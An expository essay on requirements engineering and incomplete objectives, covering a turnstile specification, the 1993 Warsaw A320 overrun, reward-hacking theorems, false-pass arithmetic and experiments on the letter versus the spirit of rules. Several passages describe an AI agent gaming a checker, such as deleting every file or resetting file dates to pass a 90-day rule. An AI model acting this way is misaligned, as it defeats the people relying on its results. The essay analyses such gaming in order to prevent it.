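The machine does not control pushes either, but it can prevent them, given the assumption about locking. That assumption covers only alternating locking and unlocking signals. Nobody has said what the turnstile does after two locking signals in a row, and it might break. The specification therefore starts by requiring the machine to alternate its signals, beginning with an unlock. When the turnstile is locked and the number of pushes equals the number of coins, the machine must not unlock it. When the turnstile is unlocked and the two numbers are equal, the machine must lock it before anyone can push again. The next push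 cannot come for 750 + 10 = 760 milliseconds under the assumption about delays, so the machine has that long to lock the turnstile.

To meet the access requirement, the machine must not lock the turnstile while there are more coins than pushes. If the turnstile is locked then, the machine must unlock it within 250 milliseconds. Jackson and Zave choose this limit so that a visitor who has paid is not kept waiting.

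Suppose the first visitor of the day inserts a coin. There is now one coin and no push, so the machine unlocks. The visitor pushes, which makes the counts equal and starts the 760-millisecond period. If the next visitor's coin drops half a second later, the machine no longer needs to lock. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits like this because the turnstile runs more smoothly.

They admit that their derivation is somewhat too informal to be a proof. A more careful version could be one, but it would still depend on the three assumptions. The 750-millisecond delay comes from hydraulic damping in the barrier. If the damper wears out and the delay falls to 500 milliseconds, a second visitor may be able to slip through before the machine locks, even though the software still meets its specification.

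The designations leave gaps too. Someone who climbs the fence has not "entered", because entering is defined as pushing the barrier all the way. Godfrey and his co-authors, who use a similar turnstile for a public park, add the assumptions that the fence is too tall to jump and too deep to burrow under, that the power never fails and that the coin slot never fills up. A parent with a small child on their shoulders can also get both of them in with one coin. The formula does not settle whether the child has entered without paying, so the zoo has to decide.

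### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one of the pilots and one passenger died. This accident is the source of the standard textbook example of a false domain assumption. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes the accident in detail.

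An A320 slows down with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Fully deploying the spoilers or reversing the engines in flight would be dangerous, so the aircraft's computers must first check that it is on the ground. They determined this from the compression of the shock absorbers in the two main landing gear legs and the speed of the wheels.

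| Braking aid | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both legs, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both legs |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both legs turning faster than 0.8 of a reference speed that the braking computer calculates |

The requirement for the reversers is roughly that the pilot can use them when the aircraft is on the runway and at no other time. The specification is that they respond when both shock absorbers are compressed. The domain assumption that connects the two is that both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

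Air traffic control had warned the crew of windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, so they approached faster than usual. At 50 feet the aircraft was flying at about 159 knots, while the reference speed for its weight was 130. (The commission gives the excess as about 20 knots in one place and about 30 in another.) There was also a strong tailwind. Because the pilot was banking to counter a crosswind, the right leg touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The recorders show the left leg touching down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the wings produced too much lift for the aircraft's weight to compress both shock absorbers, each of which needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.

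The pilot tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact with the runway, found they did not work and asked his colleague for help. The spoilers were fully out two seconds after the left landing gear touched down, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that, with about 900 metres of runway left. The aircraft was still moving at 72 knots when it reached the end.

So for nine seconds the computers blocked the reversers on an aircraft that had, by most people's standards, landed. This was a false fail, with far worse consequences than a rejected folder. The pilots seem to have made the opposite mistake during that time. According to the accident report, the bounce of the right leg gave them the false impression that both legs were on the runway.

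Textbooks usually simplify the accident. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde suggests that it might have resulted from an implicit assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. That assumption fails during aquaplaning, when tyres slide on a film of water instead of gripping the surface. The commission did find aquaplaning, probably from the start of the rollout, and blamed standing water, the high speed and three badly worn tyres. But wheel speed was only one of two ways to release the spoilers, and the reversers did not depend on it. Even on a dry runway, the reversers would have stayed locked until the left shock absorber was compressed.

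The textbook version also leaves out what the crew did. They did not act on a cockpit display showing a tailwind above the permitted limit, and they kept trying to brake when they could have taken off again. The false domain assumption was therefore one of several causes, and the conditions in the table do not show how much it contributed. The aircraft covered about 750 metres during the nine seconds, but a calculation using speeds, friction and wind is needed to tell whether earlier braking would have stopped it in time. Leyman (1996) attempted a quantitative analysis for this reason in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. He complained that much of the discussion of aircraft accidents was qualitative, which made it impossible to judge whether the disputed effects mattered, especially when software was involved.

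### What no proof about the program covers

In a normal landing, an aircraft touches the runway, puts its weight on the wheels and starts to roll almost at once. At Warsaw these events did not coincide, much as the three roles of a mother did not in the dictionary example. It is debatable whether an aircraft with one leg lightly touching and its wings still lifting is "on the runway". Crosswinds and wet runways were familiar in 1993, so this case could have been foreseen. But it shows that an unforeseen case would cause problems in the designation of a term like "on the runway" or in the assumption that connects the term to a sensor.

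Jackson makes much the same point about designations that Waismann made about definitions. The recognition rule in a designation is inevitably imperfect, because hard cases may always turn up however carefully someone writes it. He uses the same word, "mother", as an example. "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. "Natural mother" is unclear for surrogacy. "Genetic mother" resolves both problems, but may fail in what he calls a nightmare future in which genetic engineers combine the inheritance of several mothers in one child.

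Jackson concludes that a recognition rule only has to be good enough for the world as it will be during the system's working life. "b is a bird" might be an adequate rule for software in a children's zoo, but useless for software about evolution. He also advises developers to choose basic terms that people can apply reliably, and to define all other terms from those. "Flight" is a bad basic term for an airline system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two aircraft can fly the same one. Take-offs and landings are much easier to recognise, so Jackson defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the next landing by the same aircraft.

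The definition of "trip" is exact, but a passenger whose flight is cancelled has a flight in one sense and no trip. Anyone who states a requirement about trips has to decide whether it still expresses what passengers and airlines care about when they talk about flights. Exact definitions based on reliable observations reduce one source of error, but a requirement that uses them can still fail to express what people care about.

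The shared events themselves are usually free of such doubts. Jackson remarks that people may disagree about whether one car hit another, but there is no uncertainty about whether somebody hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers designed the keyboard to remove it. This makes it reasonable to demand a formal specification. A proof about a program can still be convincing and leave the customer unprotected, because it relates the program to the specification, while the requirement concerns the world outside the machine. Cox and colleagues write that "validated" can only mean informally checked when applied to the domain assumptions and the requirement itself.

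Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had made the general argument in "The Limits of Correctness" (1985). A proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with a specification. Both depend on a model of the world, and the proof does not show that the model fits the world. His opening example is a false alarm in 1960, when an American early-warning radar in Greenland registered the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack. A proof that the software met its specification would not have helped if the people who wrote the specification had not thought of the moon. Smith's argument applies to every program that acts on the world, so it can't be used to decide which programs to worry about. Writing out W for a particular system at least produces a list of claims to check.

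### Partial remedies

One remedy is what van Lamsweerde calls obstacle analysis. The engineer supposes that a listed assumption is false and looks for circumstances that would make it so, continuing until they are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and how serious they are. His example is a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The computer cannot sense what the driver wants, so the design assumes that drivers press the accelerator when and only when they want to start, and that engine speed rises when and only when they press it. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioning comes on, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when the driver did not intend to move. The engineer can then add an exception for the air conditioning or give the driver a button. The method finds only the obstacles that someone thinks of, but it is still better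 than leaving the assumption unstated.

A second kind of remedy deals with requirements that are too loose to test. Jackson mentions "The operator interface must be easy to learn" as a borderline case of what he means by a requirement. Engineers often attach a fit criterion to such a sentence, a measurement that decides whether a product satisfies it. For example, nine out of ten new operators might have to complete a standard task within half an hour of first seeing the screen. This can be checked, but it adds another domain assumption, that if people learn the standard task quickly, the interface is also easy to learn for their real work. A developer who trains operators on that one task can meet the criterion with an interface that operators hate.

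Other engineers don't treat every goal as either met or unmet. John Mylopoulos and his colleagues developed a way of reasoning about "softgoals", such as security or ease of use, which have no sharp test and can be met only to a degree. The engineer records which design decisions help or hurt each softgoal and accepts a design when the evidence in its favour is good enough. "Tidy" would be a natural softgoal, because deleting old files helps achieve it and hiding everything in one subfolder hurts it. A softgoal describes the intent more accurately than a 90-day limit does, but someone has to weigh the evidence, so a program can no longer return "pass" or "fail" by itself.

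Domain assumptions are still hard to manage. Araújo, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*, reviewed 75 papers from leading software engineering venues and found that formalising, acquiring and updating domain knowledge were still recurring challenges.

### The folder as a requirements problem

For the shared project folder, the requirement R is that the folder keeps every file the team still needs and no others. The checker can read only the files' names, dates and contents, and perhaps the contract register. A specification S in those terms is that the folder keeps every file that is in the register or has changed in the past 90 days, and no others. R follows from S if W includes the assumption that the team needs a file exactly when it is in the register or has changed in the past 90 days. The proof takes one line, since it only replaces one description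 with another. But that assumption is false, as the designer's three-year-old logo and the forty duplicate spreadsheets show.

Whether people "no longer need" something depends on them and their plans, which better code for inspecting dates won't reveal. Jackson describes a similar problem with a lift. The customer wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This is easy to write as a formula, but an ordinary lift can't detect which passenger pressed which button or which one has left. Jackson concludes that the customer needs different equipment, and that this is no longer a software problem. Checkers for agents have the same limitation whenever they inspect only part of the state that matters.

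For the folder, the equivalent of new equipment would be to have team members tag the files they want to keep. The checker can read the tags, and the new domain assumption is that people tag exactly the files they need. They will forget some files and tag others out of caution, but this assumption is probably much closer to the truth than the one about 90 days. Tagging also takes some of the effort that the team wanted to save by using an agent.

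Jackson and Zave require domain assumptions to hold however the machine behaves, which is harder to ensure for an agent than for the turnstile. The turnstile software can only lock and unlock, so it cannot insert coins or speed up the barrier. An agent with ordinary access to the folder can change modification dates, and may do so by accident when it copies or converts files. A file's date then loses any connection it had to the team's need for the file. A condition is safer if it relies on records that the agent cannot write to, such as an access log on another server.

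The scheme also assumes that the requirement already exists. Jackson and Zave leave the customer to determine the requirements, but customers often work them out as they go along. Easterbrook notes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things she wants, and he doubts that anyone can fully separate the description of a problem from the design of its solution. A team looking through a list of files marked for deletion may be deciding for the first time whether it needs the old minutes. In that case R changes while the agent is working, and a specification that followed from the old R may no longer be right.

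Where R is settled, the entailment test shows which sentence could fail, but like Waismann's argument, it does not show how often that sentence fails. Engineers sometimes write requirements that a system must meet in at least a certain percentage of cases. Van Lamsweerde says that such requirements make specifications much more complicated to derive and argue for, and that there is little support for doing so. The team could still estimate how often the sentence fails for its own folder by taking fifty files that the 90-day condition would remove and asking the people who use them which ones they need.

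## Mathematical results on incomplete objectives

Every condition tried on the shared folder leaves out something the team cares about. How much this matters depends partly on how hard the agent works to satisfy the condition, and computer scientists have proved several theorems about this in simplified models. Most of these models use scores instead of "pass" and "fail". The agent maximises one score, the proxy, while the person judges the result by another, the true reward or utility.

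### Attributes that nobody mentioned

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that includes only J of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective for as long as it can.

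Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the scores for these four. The squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100, which represents users' limited attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

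Suppose the site starts with 3 points each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. As the robot shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. But the robot can still improve its objective by taking more from diversity and well-being. It stops only when both are at zero and the other two are at about 7.1. The total is then 14.1, which is worse than at the start.

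Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and raise its score. The minimum may be tolerable, but their second theorem gives conditions under which human utility eventually falls below any given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns are roughly enough to satisfy the first condition.

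Everyday tasks meet some of these assumptions. Instructions nearly always omit something, and trade-offs are common. For example, an agent can free disk space only by deleting or shrinking files. But "tidy the folder" can be finished, and an agent that stops after the first pass does not maximise anything indefinitely. The damage is also limited, because the team can lose at most every file in the folder, or an afternoon restoring them if it has a backup. How far an unmentioned attribute can fall therefore depends largely on the agent's permissions. An open-ended instruction such as "keep our cloud bill as low as possible" fits the model much better.

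Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. With a suitable objective, any gain in the proxy is then a gain for the person, but it is hard to make a robot protect many things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees some improvement if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and works on the attributes that matter most at that moment. Without the assumption about waste, the robot might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, and in the worst case the person can do no better than switch it off immediately.

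### Proxies that are safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a more general question about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain a high reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy J₁ and a true reward J₂ are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

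J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the person worse off. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Whenever it ranks one set of cleaned rooms above another, the scores differ by at least one point, and the ignored kitchen is worth only one point, so the owner never prefers the lower-ranked set. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner prefers having those two rooms cleaned.

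The two-room proxy is safe only because the robot must either clean a room or leave it. Suppose the robot can also toss a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Under the proxy, this earns half a point on average, while cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing. The owner values the coin toss at half a point and the clean kitchen at one point, so the proxy is hackable because it scores the worse option higher.

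The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the robot can freely vary its action probabilities, even within a narrow range, then two rewards that each distinguish between some policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. Under their second theorem, a finite list of policies always has a useful proxy that is unhackable without matching the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that the second theorem needs a further condition to exclude a degenerate case, but describes the oversight as minor.

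The original abstract and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) both state the first theorem too strongly. They state that two rewards can be unhackable over all policies only if one of them is constant, which omits the case in which the two rewards rank every policy alike. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* also extends the idea to users' prompts, which it treats as imperfect proxies for what users want. This extension is only an analogy, since a prompt does not assign a score to every policy.

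The theorem applies to a checker if a pass counts as one point. Suppose a checker passes every properly tidied folder but also passes an empty one. One agent tidies the folder properly nine times out of ten and leaves an obvious mess the tenth time, so it passes 90 per cent of the time. Another agent always deletes everything and passes every time. Training that rewards passes would favour the second agent.

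Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, though, that hackability is a very strict test, and they write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking." A single reversed pair makes a reward hackable, even if no agent would ever encounter that pair. They remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters if the dishwashing reward undervalues that outcome.

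### Weaker definitions and newer theorems

Later papers have mostly changed the definition or the assumptions rather than disputed the proofs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. It defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves people worse off than the base policy would. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove, under its own assumptions, that a repaired proxy is not hackable. This standard seems closer to what an office needs, because a team that lets an agent tidy its folder wants a better result than it would have had otherwise and can accept a checker that ranks some strange pair of outcomes wrongly.

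*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a broad class of methods that have a single setting for the strength of optimisation. It proves that, as optimisation gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, as in the website example, there is one best setting, and optimising more strongly than that lowers the true reward. Finding that setting requires some measurement of the true reward, which the person lacked.

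Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much information about a person's preferences a fixed objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must cover in case most turn out to be unattainable. For an agent running an energy grid's software, they suggest that identifying one outcome would take terabytes and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

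The size of the bound depends heavily on such guesses. Suppose the threshold for safety is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, pursuing an arbitrary goal scores about 0.001, and a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome. The formula then gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte. The true requirement could be much higher, but half a megabyte is not prohibitive.

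The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes within a known group share a value, and argue that the requirement would probably remain enormous. But they still treat the groups as independent of one another, and ordinary preferences are more regular. For example, someone who wants to keep one live contract almost certainly wants to keep the others. They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even an objective that carries very little information can produce a benefit if the agent optimises it only weakly.

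*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses similar premises to call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. It argues that some gap between the proxy and the intended goal is inevitable. It also assumes that such systems will tend to seek power or resources whatever their goals, so its argument concerns much more than office tasks.

An agent with the right objective can still have false beliefs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that when an agent plans with an inaccurate model, reversed rankings are again essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees a way to avoid them. The inaccurate model is the mathematical counterpart of a false domain assumption, and the result means that perfecting the objective would not be enough. However, the paper derives a planning horizon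 within which the agent can avoid reversals above a chosen size.

### Why contracts have gaps

Economists have studied incomplete objectives for decades in the form of contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend the seller to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay if the peas are rotten.

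Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody can think of everything, or because writing more terms costs more than it saves. The parties may also leave out a term because no court could verify whether someone had kept it. Other gaps are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or prefer to let a better-informed judge settle any dispute. One party may keep quiet about a possible problem because raising it would reveal something valuable. Someone who gives an instruction to tidy a folder deliberately leaves some details to settle later, since it is often easier to answer questions about particular files than to write rules for all of them in advance.

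Adding a term can even make a contract worse. In a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an agent divides its effort between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are not. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect teaching creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, if a team cannot measure whether it will need a file later, it might do better not to score an agent on the number of files removed, because even an accurate count would encourage the agent to remove files the team needs.

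Contracts work despite their gaps because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded for moving boxes with a person paid to do the same job. Neither the reward nor the contract mentions a vase that appears in the way. The robot knocks it over, while the person walks round it because they would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if they broke it. Courts and social norms supply the missing term, which can vary with the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase.

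Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will need to draw on norms in this way. Language models learn from text that is full of such norms, so a current agent might well avoid the vase without being told to. But a checker that counts boxes doesn't reward this, and training against that checker could make the agent less likely to do it. The comparison with people is also incomplete because a worker, unlike an agent, has an income and a reputation to lose.

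### How often a pass is false

The theorems describe agents that optimise strongly, but an imperfect checker can also mislead people when nobody is trying to exploit it. Let a be the share of attempts in which the agent meets the intent, and f the share of its failures that the checker passes. Assume that there are no false fails. The share of passes that are false is then

(1 − a)f / (a + (1 − a)f)

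Suppose f is 5 per cent and the agent makes 1,000 attempts. If a is 80 per cent, 800 attempts succeed and 10 of the 200 failures also pass, so about 1 per cent of passes are false. If a is 10 per cent, 100 attempts succeed and 45 of the 900 failures pass, so 31 per cent of passes are false with the same checker. To bring that down to 1 per cent, f would have to fall to about 0.11 per cent.

The difference matters when false passes do serious harm. At a success rate of 80 per cent, accepting whatever passes is worthwhile unless a false pass does more than 80 times as much harm as a success does good. At 10 per cent, the limit falls to about 2.2 times, which the harm from losing a contract would easily exceed.

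Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. An agent that cannot do the task still has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Real attempts are rarely independent. Trying again raises the chance less if the agent keeps making the same mistake, and may raise it more if the agent learns from each rejection.

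Most collections of tasks include both easy and hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. With one attempt per task, about 7 per cent of passes are false. If the agent can try up to 20 times and stops at the first pass, about 40 per cent of passes are false, because the extra attempts mostly produce passes on tasks it cannot do.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this with programming problems, using a short set of tests as the checker and a longer set to detect false passes. Programs that passed the short tests were more likely to fail the long ones if they came from weaker models. The formula predicts this pattern even if f is the same for every model, so the pattern alone does not show that weaker models' failures are harder to catch. With a penalty for false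 passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. These models are now old, but the limit follows from the arithmetic. At a success rate of 10 per cent and an f of 5 per cent, no number of attempts at the same task makes an accepted result more than 69 per cent likely to be right.

Whether a condition formalises a task "well enough" therefore depends on the agent as well as the condition. A 90-day rule that is adequate for an agent that usually tidies well may be useless for one that seldom does, or for one that keeps trying until an attempt passes. Benchmark audits measure the rate of false passes, and experiments on agents measure how often they exploit a checker, but neither rate necessarily holds for a harder task or a more persistent agent.

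Given their assumptions, the theorems can rule out certain guarantees. For example, nobody can promise that rewarding passes is always safe when the agent can obtain a false pass and is free to vary its behaviour. The theorems also indicate which assumptions are worth breaking. A team can restrict the agent's permissions to reduce the possible losses, or limit its number of attempts.

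## Experiments on people when letter and spirit part

The theorems about proxies assume that the person has a true reward, so there is always a fact about which results they would accept. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested something close to this assumption. They describe a case in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, then ask people for a verdict. Nearly all of these experiments concern prohibitions, such as parking rules, rather than tasks.

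### Broken rules that few people want to enforce

Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 81 adults to imagine driving on a country road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, some at 57 and others at 87. Three quarters of those at 57 said they were breaking the law, but none thought they should get a ticket. Of those at 87, 88 per cent thought they should get one.

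Driving at 87 is a bigger breach as well as a more dangerous one, and people may tolerate small breaches of any rule. A second experiment, with 61 adults, addressed this by asking about a university garage that forbade parking on or across the painted lines. The instructions said the rule was meant to stop drivers from blocking other vehicles. One photograph showed a car over the line beside a wall, and the other showed it over the line into the next space. Large majorities recognised both as illegal. When the car blocked the next space, 97 per cent thought the driver should get a ticket, compared with 52 per cent when it was beside the wall.

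About half the participants still wanted to ticket a driver who had blocked nobody. The same share thought this driver had violated the law's intention, even though they had just read what it was. Perhaps they assumed that the university also wanted tidy parking. In any case, stating a purpose doesn't guarantee that people will apply it in the same way.

In their student thesis, *The Letter Versus The Spirit of The Law*, Gordon and Garcia tried to measure how much leeway people allow. They told 108 students and alumni of the University of Michigan that the law let them catch five trout a day. Those asked how many fish it would be fair to catch before getting a ticket answered 5.75 on average, while those asked how many the law allowed answered 5.08. The survey asked for a number of five or more, so nobody could call for stricter enforcement, which probably raised the average. The result still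 suggests that a checker with a limit of exactly five would be stricter than some people consider fair. The same problem arises when programmers code a speed limit.

Children make the same distinction. Bregant (2018), in *The Intuitive Jurisprudence of Punishment*, showed a video to 76 children aged 4 to 10 at a science museum. In the story, teachers let each child take home only four library books, because any extra books don't fit in a backpack and get lost or dirty. A boy, Timmy, takes six, two of them for a sick friend. All 39 children who saw this version said that Timmy had broken the rule and should miss recess. In the other version, he had brought an extra-large backpack. Of the 37 children who saw it, 34 said he had broken the rule, but only one wanted him to miss recess.

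The children might have assumed that the books got dirty only when Timmy had an ordinary backpack. Bregant therefore ran a second study in which the narrator said that the books arrived clean in both versions. The children still disapproved much more when Timmy had no large backpack.

A third study, with 99 children, kept Timmy's behaviour the same and changed the teachers' reason for the rule. When the teachers were worried about lost and dirty books, every child wanted to punish him. When they were worried that other children might find no books left, only 2 of 49 did. Taking six books leaves the same number for others whoever reads them, but the children evidently took this reason to be about sharing. Timmy was helping a sick friend in every version. Bregant acknowledges that this may explain why so few children wanted to punish him when the rule's purpose was intact, but it can't explain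 why changing the reason reversed their verdict.

In the third study, the rule's wording and the number of books are the same in both versions, so a checker that reads only these must return the same verdict for both. To match the children's judgments, it would also need the teachers' reason as an input.

### Where people keep to the words

Some actions obey a rule's words but defeat its purpose. In another experiment by Garcia and colleagues, 60 adults read about a university that let any car with a disabled licence plate use reserved parking spaces, so that disabled people would have accessible parking. Some participants imagined being disabled but driving a friend's car without the plate. The others imagined driving a car with the plate although they were not disabled.

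| Judgement | Disabled driver, no plate | Non-disabled driver, with plate |
|---|---|---|
| The parking was illegal | 83% | 23% |
| It violated the law's intention | 37% | 80% |
| The driver should get a ticket | 57% | 33% |

Garcia and colleagues compare the last row with the 100 and 0 per cent that a strict reading of the law would require, and conclude that the spirit matters even when nobody breaks the letter. The comparison shows that people depart from the strict reading, but the experiment does not support the idea that purpose outweighs wording. More people wanted to ticket the disabled driver, who broke only the letter, than the driver who broke only the spirit, though with so few participants this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

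In two other studies in the same paper, people who judged an act to be a stronger violation of a law's purpose also favoured punishment more. One study used cases of speeding, undeclared income and fishing, and the other used a real shooting in Georgia. Both are correlational, so people may have first decided that somebody deserved punishment and then concluded that he had violated the law's purpose.

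The parking law also shows why a rule's letter and spirit can differ. Garcia and colleagues point out that an officer can easily see a plate or placard, but would have to inspect drivers to find out who is disabled. The plate serves as a proxy for disability, and a driver who isn't disabled can exploit that proxy much as an agent can satisfy a 90-day rule by resetting the dates on old files.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested the disagreement between Hart and Fuller. In one study, 200 volunteers, about half of them with some legal training, judged cases under four rules, including the ban on vehicles and Fuller's ban on sleeping in the station. A third rule was a man's ban on shoes in his home, meant to keep it clean. One friend tries on a brand-new pair indoors, which breaks the wording of the rule but dirties nothing.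 Another walks through mud barefoot and comes in, which follows the wording but dirties the home.

The estimated probability that a participant would say the rule had been broken was 62 per cent for cases like the new shoes and 22 per cent for cases like the muddy feet. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it forbids something like the new shoes and under-inclusive when it allows something like the muddy feet. A checker that enforced John's words would give the new shoes a false fail and the muddy feet a false pass. Most participants would say that the barefoot friend had not broken the rule, but John would presumably still object to the mud on his floor.

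*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports a survey experiment in 15 countries in which people mostly relied on a rule's letter when deciding what violated it. This tendency was markedly stronger in some countries than in others, because people's moral views of the act influenced their verdicts to different degrees. Legal experts were more inclined than other people to set their moral views aside.

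Part of the explanation may be that words are easier to agree on. In a two-player game, participants who had an incentive to coordinate their answers but could not communicate kept more closely to the literal meaning. Hannikainen suggests that people who disagree about the morality behind a rule can still expect one another to recognise what it literally says. Someone instructing an agent needs this common ground less, since the agent can ask. But the game also suggests that if several people judge an agent's results and earn a bonus for agreeing with one another, they may become more literal than the person who gave the instruction.

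### The question changes the verdict

These findings seem to conflict. The children in Bregant's study cared about the rule's purpose, while most of the volunteers in Struchiner's kept to the wording. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers asked. The same children gave opposite answers to "Did Timmy break the rule?" and "Should Timmy miss recess?"

Struchiner and colleagues noticed a subtler version of this in their early studies, which asked about the words and the purpose alongside the main question and so might have changed how people answered it. They therefore wrote 24 borderline cases and asked each of 175 volunteers only one kind of question about them. In one case, the law forbids sending text messages while driving, and a driver dictates a message to his phone and causes a serious accident. Across the 24 cases, judgements of whether somebody had broken the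 rule correlated about as strongly with moral blame (0.61) as with the wording (0.55).

This study changed both the type of case and the number of questions. A further study with 364 people used clear cases again and varied only which questions appeared together. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that somebody had broken the rule.

| | Breaks the words only | Breaks the purpose only |
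|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| With a question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

People treated the two kinds of case alike when they were not asked about blame. Adding a question about blame made them more willing to say that the harmless friend in new shoes had broken the rule, but hardly changed their view of the case of the muddy feet. Struchiner and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret questions in conversation. People who can express their moral view by answering the question about blame assume that the question about the rule must be asking something else, so they answer it according to the rule's wording.

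The same thing could happen when researchers ask people to judge an agent's work. Asked "Did the agent follow the instruction?", people may answer about the letter, particularly if the next question is whether the result is any good. Researchers who want to count false passes should therefore ask people whether they accept the result, preferably as the first question.

### How well any condition could match people's verdicts

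When people disagree about a case, no single verdict can satisfy all of them. The first study by Struchiner and colleagues lets us calculate how much this limits a checker. In the study's scenario, a customer's dog runs about and barks in a restaurant. The owner then bans dogs and says the aim is to avoid nuisance to customers. Each of 272 volunteers judged four of eight cases, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the thing "was a dog" and whether it bothered other customers.

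| What the customer brought | Said the customer broke the rule | "Was a dog" | Bothered customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a realistic pig costume | 98% | 5.80 | 4.72 |
| Misbehaving dog | 96% | 6.31 | 4.94 |
| Quiet dog in a purse | 90% | 6.10 | 2.58 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.45 | 2.52 |
| Stuffed dog (taxidermy) | 44% | 4.99 | 3.09 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.34 | 4.62 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.71 | 3.84 |
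| Goldfish | 7% | 1.40 | 2.18 |

With the eight cases weighted equally, a checker that sides with the majority in every case matches 79 per cent of the individual judgements, and no condition can do better. The literal condition that a customer may not bring a living dog also matches 79 per cent, because it departs from the majority only on the guide dog, where opinion was almost evenly split. A condition based only on the stated purpose, one that bans whatever scored above the midpoint for bothering customers, would match only 64 per cent, mainly because it would allow the quiet dog and ban the robot.

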